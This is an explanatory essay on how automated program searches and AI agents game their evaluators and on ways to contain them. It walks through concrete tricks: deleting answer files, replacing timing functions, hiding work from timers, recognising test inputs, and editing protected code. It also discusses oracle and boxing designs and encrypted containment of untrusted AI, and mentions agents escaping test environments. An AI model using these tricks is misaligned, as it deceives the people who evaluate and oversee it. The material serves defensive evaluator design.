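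In this case the feedback loop ran from the wiring, through the radio waves it picked up, to the measured strength and frequency that determined the score. Two choices in the evaluator made this possible. It rewarded noise, so the search favored any circuit that amplified, and it measured the output so briefly that a signal picked up from outside looked steady. Layzell had anticipated interference from the mains hum but not from the computers.

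The real oscillators depended on their surroundings too:

- Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent.
- Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, once the computer reset the switches, but only if it set them in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits needed a charge left behind by that sequence.
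- In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to earth through it.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how evolution produces new senses, so they did not regard this as a failure. They argued that tighter constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would rule out unconventional designs.

### Winning by exhausting memory

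Lehman and colleagues also describe a tournament in which the side channel was an opponent's memory. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, where five in a row won. Most of the programs searched through possible moves. One was an evolved neural network that received the board and returned the coordinates of its move. Its output passed through an exponential function, so the coordinates could be enormous.

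The search came to favour networks that opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. For example, a move 10,000 squares away in both directions would require a board of 100 million squares. At one byte per square, that board would need 100 megabytes, more than most personal computers had in 1997.

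The feedback loop ran from the network's move to the opponent's memory, then to the crash and the win. This is a real counterpart to Gwern's story about a chess search, except that the tic-tac-toe network did its damage through its intended output rather than a side effect. A function that takes a board and returns two numbers can be pure, so banning side effects wouldn't have prevented the crash. Separate virtual machines wouldn't have either, because the opponent would have crashed inside its own.

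### Deleted files and recognised tests

Some of the other cases in the collection do involve side effects. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and keeps the versions that pass the most tests. In one experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score. This ruined the search, because the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones.

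In another project, the evaluator limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. In a third experiment, GenProg had to repair a sorting program. It produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. A pure, total language would have prevented programs from deleting files or sleeping forever, but not from returning an empty list.

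A candidate may evolve to behave differently when it is being tested. Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to stop its self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Both strategies needed only the ordinary inputs and a source of randomness.

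These accounts come from the researchers involved, but a collection of surprising cases cannot show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the same approach with 26 more recent cases from across machine learning, most of them newly documented. They argue, and may well be right, that models trained on internet-scale data have not removed the problem and can make it worse.

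### Rejected GPU code in 2026

In *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, AI agents searched for fast GPU code to solve 235 problems taken from real AI models. The evaluator checked each submission's output and measured its running time. It rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for gaming the evaluation.

Some of the rejected submissions used a *loophole*, meaning they earned a high score through their intended output without doing the task the benchmark was meant to measure. The rest used a *leak past the evaluator*, meaning they raised their score by interfering with the measurement or by carrying information from one run to the next. The last row of the table is the total minus the other rows.

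| Method | Rejected | How it raised the score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | 259 | Calculated with shorter, less accurate numbers and converted the results afterwards | Loophole |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | Replaced the functions that report elapsed time | Leak |
| Work hidden from the timer | 100 | Ran the calculation in a separate queue that the timer didn't cover | Leak |
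| Replayed results | 67 | Saved the answer during the correctness check and copied it during the timed runs | Leak |
| Other methods | 29 | Hid work in parallel tasks, or skipped the calculation after passing the first check | Leak |

By this sorting, leaks make up 330 of the 589 cases, or 56 percent. But whether reduced precision counts as cheating depends on the rules of the task, and Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the answers are accurate enough.

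The feedback loops are easy to identify because the score depended on measured time. An altered timing function changed the reported time directly. Hidden work and replayed results left the timer unchanged but moved the calculation to where it wasn't timed. All of these leaks passed through software. The evaluator fixed the GPU's clock speed and emptied one of its caches before every timed run, which closed some of the physical paths. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would exploit heat or leftover cache contents if they could.

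The figures also count only what the evaluator flagged. The evaluator relied partly on a language model, which could miss a trick or reject a legitimate program. Unlike a blind search, the agents could read and reason about code. In each round they could also build on valid solutions from earlier rounds, so an undetected trick could spread. The figures don't separate tricks that an agent planned from ones that it found by chance and kept.

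GPU programs can record a sequence of operations and replay it later with less overhead. In one submission, the first pass did the calculation and stored the correct output, but the recording failed to capture the work. Every timed replay did nothing and finished almost instantly, while the right answer was still in memory from the first pass. It can be hard to judge whether such a case is an exploit, because a programmer could make the same mistake by accident.

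### Right answers left in memory

An earlier evaluator had a similar flaw that no candidate caused. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write GPU code using problems from the KernelBench benchmark. The benchmark's evaluator ran the candidate immediately after a trusted reference program. The candidate's output could then occupy the memory block that had held the reference output and still contained the correct answer.

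Suppose a candidate program must output a list of 1,000 numbers but calculates only the first 250. If the memory for the other 750 still contains the reference program's results, the whole list is correct. The candidate passes the correctness test and may take only about a quarter of the time, which improves its speed score.

Baronio and colleagues fixed the flaw by running the candidate first. They don't report that their model ever exploited it, so this is evidence about evaluators more than about searches. But a search could easily have found it, because candidates often have bugs that make them skip part of the work, and here such a bug would have earned a reward.

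Their smaller early models did exploit loopholes. Some simply copied the reference program, which was written in the PyTorch library, instead of writing GPU code. Others wrote faulty GPU code and fell back on the reference when it failed. Baronio and colleagues think this happened because the models were too weak to solve the problems honestly, and the arithmetic of their training method supports them. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, so a copy scored 1.3. Training then compared 16 answers to the same problem by subtracting the average score from each and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If one answer is a copy and the other 15 score 0, the copy receives

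(1.3 − 0.081) ÷ 0.315 ≈ 3.9.

If eight of the 16 had scored 1.3, each of those eight would have received only 1. A single cheating answer among failures therefore gets almost four times as much reinforcement as it would in a group where half the answers succeed.

Stronger models find subtler loopholes. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked several such models to speed up *ReLU*, an operation that replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard tests contained no negative numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether its input had the same dimensions as the test data and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The program passed, with a reported speed 374 times that of the reference.

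Zhang and colleagues added tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers, and compared the programs with a faster version of PyTorch. The average speed of GPT-5.5's programs fell from 1.43 times the reference to 0.88 times. The faster reference accounts for more of that drop than the extra tests do, so most of the apparent gain came from a weak comparison, not from cheating. In the ReLU program, however, the check on dimensions has no purpose except to recognise the test.

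### A cache policy that discarded nothing

A language model reading a long text stores intermediate results for each word or word fragment in a *KV cache*, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for programs that decide which entries to discard. Each candidate returned a list of the entries to keep and was scored on how well the model then answered questions about the text.

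Two of four similar runs scored 95.6 at a setting that should have discarded 88 percent of the cache. That was suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with the whole cache, and both programs turned out to have kept every entry. The original code ranked the entries and returned the last *k*, where *k* was the number allowed. The language model proposing changes had deleted `[-k:]`, so the function returned the entire list.

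A longer list filled more of the cache, which improved the answers and raised the score. The evaluator never checked the list's length against the limit. This was a loophole, since the candidate used only its intended output. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. Their best policy that did not exploit the evaluator scored 84.6.

The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. Comments in the file marked which part the search could change, and the function that picked the final entries was outside that part. But the search software didn't enforce the markers, and its instructions to the language model didn't mention them. In round 1,264 the model rewrote the protected function and dropped the same five characters. The new program scored 95.6 and replaced the previous leader, from round 1,073, which had legitimately scored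 90.7.

This time the search got past a boundary as well as exploiting a missing rule. It did so by editing text before the program ran, so a sandbox that only confines running candidates would not have detected it. Neither failure required much intelligence. A blind search constantly makes changes like deleting five characters, and the reward for this deletion was immediate.

### Rowhammer, radio transmission and hypervisor flaws

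No search in these cases flipped bits through rowhammer, sent a radio message or escaped through a hypervisor flaw unless it was built to. The evolved radio comes closest, but it only received signals. The rowhammer tool Blacksmith doesn't count because it was designed to flip bits. The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 don't count either, because they planned their actions instead of searching blindly.

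The absence of such cases fits the theory of selection, but it is weak evidence because hardly anybody would notice one. Layzell discovered the radio only by connecting an oscilloscope to circuits that already had good scores. If a flipped bit improved a candidate's score, most engineers would see an odd result that disappeared on the next run, or they might think the candidate was good if the improvement recurred.

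### How far the cases apply to pure languages

Thompson's and Layzell's searches controlled physical connections, which a pure program can't do. Bird and Layzell give three conditions for a search to produce a new sensor: it must test candidates in the real world, the candidates' parts must not be restricted to assigned roles, and those parts must be sensitive to many outside influences. A pure language doesn't meet the second condition, because every operation has a fixed meaning. The processor running it largely fails to meet the third, because its clock and voltage limits are meant to keep small physical differences from affecting the results.

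Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation can't produce a new sensor, because its programmer has decided in advance what can affect what. A pure program on a correctly working machine is similarly limited. The evolved radio therefore supports restricting the language, but it doesn't suggest that a pure candidate could also create a new sensor.

Running time is the exception. A search for the fastest sorting routine may find one that is fastest only on the machine that timed it, just as Thompson's circuit suited only one chip.

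In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The simulator penalised large forces, but a force too large for it to store came out as zero. The search quickly found programs that scored perfectly by braking with enormous force. A side-effect-free program could do this too, because the fault was in the evaluator's arithmetic and the program only had to return a large number.

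Some of the rejected GPU programs replaced a timing function, started hidden work or saved an answer for the next run, all of which require operations that a pure language lacks. Restricting Lin and colleagues' agents to such a language should have prevented most of the 330 leaks. The 259 reduced-precision programs would still have been possible if the language offered lower-precision numbers. This is an inference from how the tricks worked, since the agents wrote ordinary Python and GPU code.

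In a pure language, two of these tricks can also occur without any cheating by the candidate. Some agents returned objects that did no calculation until the evaluator compared them with the right answer, after the timer had stopped. Haskell routinely delays calculation in the same way, so an evaluator that times a Haskell candidate has to make sure the result is fully calculated before it stops the timer. A compiler may also reuse a pure function's result, so an evaluator that times 50 identical runs could measure one calculation and 49 reuses of its result.

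Requiring pure functions would make the leftover answers in KernelBench harder to access, because a pure function can't return memory it never filled in. But a type checker would still accept the ReLU shortcut, the distant tic-tac-toe move and the eviction policy that kept everything, because all three are ordinary functions from inputs to outputs.

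## Cutting the path from side effect to score

Even when an engineer can't prevent a candidate program from warming the chip or filling the cache, they can often keep those side effects from improving its score. In the sorting search, the first thing to change is how the evaluator measures speed.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

The evaluator can run each routine in an interpreter that carries out one instruction at a time and adds a fixed cost for each. Suppose a comparison or a copy costs 1 and a conditional copy costs 2. A routine with 3 comparisons, 2 copies and 6 conditional copies then costs

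3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17

on any machine, at any temperature. A routine that heats the chip still slows the next one by 5 percent, but the slower time doesn't enter anyone's score. Cache contents, processor frequency and the order of the runs stop mattering too. A memory fault can still pay if it changes a stored count or turns a wrong output into a right one.

The drawback is that the search now finds the routine with the lowest score according to the table of instruction weights, and that routine may not be the fastest. A real processor can run several instructions at once if none depends on another's result, so two routines with the same score can take different times.

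A detailed simulator predicts speed better than a table of costs. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to search for better code for tasks such as scheduling and load balancing. They report that such searches mostly score candidates in simulators, partly because a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. None of their ten tasks took more than eight hours or cost more than $30. But they warn that accurate simulators of complex systems are hard to build. A search can also exploit a simulator's errors, as Feldt's did when it found that enormous braking forces counted as zero.

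A compromise is to count steps during the search and time only the finalists. If 1 percent of routines have a helpful leak, the chance that 100 finalists include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, so a routine with a leak may still win. But no later generation builds on the timing results, so the search can't assemble an exploit from many small parts that each improve the time.

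The evaluator should also reserve a fixed share of memory for each candidate before the run. Limiting each candidate isn't enough if the limits add up to more memory than the machine has, because candidates can then still leave one another short. On a machine with 8 gigabytes to spare, 16 candidates can have half a gigabyte each, and one that needs more fails without affecting the rest. Routines that sort three numbers in registers don't need this limit.

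### Grading in another process

Separate grading runs the candidate in one process and keeps the clock, the correct answers and the scores in another. Only the candidate's output passes between them, so the candidate can't replace the timing function or find the answers in its own memory.

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines separate grading with measuring a whole system. Its 31 tasks are in Triton, a language for GPU code, and come from changes that developers had accepted into widely used AI software. The benchmark puts each generated function back into that software and runs a language model with it. A separate client program measures the delay between sending a request and receiving the reply.

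This arrangement should defeat most of the tricks that NVIDIA's benchmark caught. The client waits for the complete reply, so calculations hidden in another queue either delay the reply or finish too late and corrupt it. Replaying an old result soon causes errors, because thousands of later calculations use the function's output. Huang and colleagues argue this from the benchmark's design, not from recorded attempts to cheat it.

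The accuracy test also found unintentional errors. One function passed every test in isolation but added numbers in an order that varied from run to run, and rounded them differently from the original. These small errors accumulated over many layers and thousands of steps until the language model did worse on a mathematics test. Across five model configurations, 43 percent of attempts passed all the isolated tests, but only 19 percent also kept the language model accurate and nearly as fast as the developers' own version.

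Measuring a whole system makes small improvements harder to detect. If a sorting routine takes a tenth of a program's running time, making the routine 4 percent faster saves only 0.4 percent of the total. The benchmark's timings varied by about 1 percent between runs, which would hide the gain. Heat and cache effects still influence the result, because they change the delay that the client measures.

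### Other machines and another interpreter

A routine whose speed depends on one machine's peculiarities should lose its advantage on another. The engineer can time each finalist on processors from two manufacturers, compare it with a standard routine on both, and rank it by the worse result, so that a leak improves the ranking only if it helps on both machines.

AlphaDev's fifth-percentile timing on 100 machines gave less protection than this, because a leak that sped up a routine on only six machines could still have determined its score.

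A second, independently written interpreter can reveal bugs in the first. If the two produce different outputs or step counts for a routine, the evaluator rejects the routine.

The second test works best if its results never feed back into the search. If they guide every round, the search will favour whatever scores well on both machines. Repeating the whole search until something passes has a similar effect. If each search produces a leak with a 1 percent chance of passing the second test, the chance that at least one passes in 100 searches is again about 63 percent.

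| Measure | Leaks that no longer pay | Leaks that still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Counting steps | Heat, cache contents, changes in processor speed | Memory faults that alter a count or an output; interpreter bugs |
| Reserving memory | Using up memory that rivals need | Anything that affects running time |
| Grading in another process | Altering the clock, reading the answers | Heat, cache effects, memory faults |
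| Other hardware and another interpreter | Effects peculiar to one machine or interpreter | Effects common to both, such as slowing the next routine with heat |

None of these measures makes up for incomplete tests, such as the six sorting tests in a language with constants.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

People who act on a program's answers can become part of its feedback loop. For example, a program rewarded for accurate forecasts can raise its score by making forecasts that people's reactions help make come true.

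Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this reward from an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. In occasional, randomly chosen cases, called *erasures*, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system scores it against the true outcome once that is known. This *counterfactual oracle* gains nothing from influencing a reader, because every answer that people read earns zero.

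Suppose the oracle must predict a number *F*, answers *o*, and scores −(*F* − *o*)² after an erasure. Its average score is then

−(variance of *F*) − (*m* − *o*)²,

where *m* is the average value of *F* when nobody reads the answer. The best answer is *m*.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company earned 70 percent of its normal profit plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For a company that would normally earn 6, the counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, and after publication the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication could have predicted 10.5 and been right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle doesn't exploit such self-fulfilling predictions, but its published forecasts are wrong whenever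 publishing them changes the outcome.

The design requires a grader that the oracle can't manipulate and questions whose answers a machine can check later. After an erasure, people also mustn't ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, since 1,000 scored examples take about 100,000 questions if erasures happen once in 100 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every answer.

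A more serious limitation is that the method works only if the oracle affects the world through its answer alone. Its computer still gives off heat and radio waves during an erasure, which is when the score counts. The oracle could therefore still raise its score through a leak that changes the outcome or the grading.

### A boxed agent that cares only about the current episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) uses timing to remove an agent's reward for effects on the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

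The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It might persuade the operator to do something outside, but by the time the operator acts, all the rewards for that episode are final. In a causal diagram, no path runs from the agent's action through the outside world to a reward it is trying to maximise.

Cohen and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. The computer's memory holds the rewards, so an agent might come to believe that its reward is the stored number rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to get the operator to start an outside process that later changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well.

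Their remedy is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½ and tracking outside events takes 10 extra cells, a model that tracks them starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on models that give it no incentive to affect the outside world approaches 1.

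The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with such an incentive needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is modest. Among successful game-playing programs, those for larger environments used more memory. The agent must also start with the true model among the models it considers, which makes the method far too slow to run. The proof also requires that no information leave the sealed room during an episode and that nobody tamper with the computer.

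Other objections are that the agent has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, and that it might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing outside. They offer only informal arguments about the period before the agent has learned enough for the theorem to apply.

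The principle is easy to apply to sorting. The evaluator resets the cache before each run and records the score before anything else can change it. But an evolutionary search selects over many runs, so a benefit that arrives after one run may still help a routine's descendants. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop restored an incentive in this way.

### Running a program under encryption

Kosoy's proposed remedy was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, someone disguises 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 50 and 70. The computer adds 53 and 74 to get 127, and anyone who knows the secret numbers can subtract their sum, 120, to recover 7. *Fully* homomorphic schemes allow multiplication as well as addition, which is enough for any calculation.

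In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed using this method to contain an untrusted AI:

1. The operator encrypts the AI's program and runs it on a computer that doesn't have the secret key.
2. The program produces an encrypted answer, and the operator destroys the program.
3. An automatic test checks the answer while it is still encrypted, and the operator decrypts only the result, pass or fail.
4. If the answer passes, the operator can use it. In Christiano's version the answer is the code of a safe AI, which the operator also runs encrypted, decrypting only its output.

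The computer still gives off heat and radio waves, but they reveal nothing useful about the program and the program can't control them. If an observer could tell a dangerous program from a harmless one of the same size by watching the computer, they would have broken the encryption. The encryption's security depends on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard but haven't proved hard. The computer that holds the secret key can still leak it through its own side channels.

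In a program search, making all candidates the same size and running them for the same number of steps would remove the covariance between side effects and score. The candidates would all heat the chip alike, so differences in heat couldn't affect their relative scores. But they would also take the same time, so the evaluator couldn't use a clock to find the fastest sorting routine.

Encryption gives no protection once the operator decrypts the answer. A passing answer can carry extra information only if more than one answer could pass the test. If 1,024 different sorting routines pass, the program's output can carry 10 bits through which routine it returns. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits an oracle to a short list of safe answers, but they warn that two answers that are each safe alone can be dangerous together.

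### How slow encrypted computing is

Encrypted calculations can take thousands or tens of thousands of times longer on today's processors, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. The slowdown can be much greater for single operations. *Let’s Talk How TFHE Became Practical*, by Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues, gives roughly 8 to 96 milliseconds for one 64-bit addition, depending on the hardware, which is 24 million to 288 million clock cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor.

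Even so, researchers can now run fairly large neural networks on encrypted text. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports that a language model took 366.4 seconds to process a prompt of 128 words or word fragments on one GPU. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports 21.6 seconds for prompt processing with the same model on eight GPUs.

These systems hide the data but leave the sequence of operations public. That isn't enough to contain an untrusted candidate, because its text would determine the pattern of memory accesses. The engineer has to encrypt the program too and run it on a fixed interpreter, which is even slower. *Virtual Secure Platform* (2020) describes a processor of this kind that took about one second per clock cycle on four GPUs. At one instruction per cycle, testing an 11-instruction sorting routine on six inputs would take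 66 seconds, and testing AlphaDev's 12 million programs at that rate would take 25 years. *HEGIDE* (Dumezy, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer processor that also hides the program, and describes the usual overhead of doing so as impractical.

The essay *FHE Can't Save Us* estimates the slowdown at a thousand to a million times and concludes that Christiano's proposal isn't feasible for advanced AI. Its example of nine seconds to multiply two 32-bit numbers is far longer than the times Gardrat and colleagues give. Special hardware may also help. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that the chip performs the mathematical operations behind this encryption 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor, though those figures are for individual operations, not whole programs. The essay's conclusion is convincing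 for training a large AI, but less so for running a small program once to get a valuable answer.

### Programs with other goals

Apart from encryption, all these measures work by removing a reward. This is effective against blind search but gives little protection against a program that plans toward a goal other than a high score.

The counterfactual oracle and the boxed agent are meant for systems that plan, but both designs assume that the system's goal is to maximise the reward its designers defined. If a planner has a different goal, getting its answer read or the door opened could serve that goal regardless of the reward.

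A planner may act on a feedback loop that doesn't exist, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. An engineer who removes a feedback loop should therefore tell the model that proposes candidates how scoring works, though the model may still act as if the loop existed.

Encryption limits physical leaks whatever the program's goal, but not what a planner puts in its answer.

### Combining barriers

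Since each measure leaves some leaks in place, it makes sense to use several. If three barriers each fail once in 100 runs, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But suppose that once in 1,000 runs a single flaw defeats all three. The combined failure rate is then about

0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001,

roughly a thousand times higher. A fourth barrier with the same flaw would hardly change it.

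Barriers that work by different methods may still share hardware. A type checker, a hypervisor and a separate grading process on one machine all depend on the same memory chips, so a memory fault might defeat any of them. Error-correcting memory reduces this risk, and grading on a second machine protects the scores from faults in the first.

Barriers can also depend on one another. In the design by Cohen and colleagues, the sealed room prevents outside effects, and the end of the episode removes the reward for them. But if a signal could leave the room and raise the reward before the episode ended, both barriers would fail.

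A blind search gets past three barriers far sooner if its score improves at each one, just as it finds an exploit sooner when each part is rewarded separately. An evaluator that detects a candidate crossing any barrier should therefore give it the lowest possible score.

A planner doesn't need these intermediate rewards and may look for a shared flaw directly, so accidental failure rates are a poor guide to what it could do. If a language model proposes the candidates, at least one barrier should work whatever code it proposes. For sorting, Ullrich and Hack's register-only language is one such barrier, and it takes little effort to adopt.
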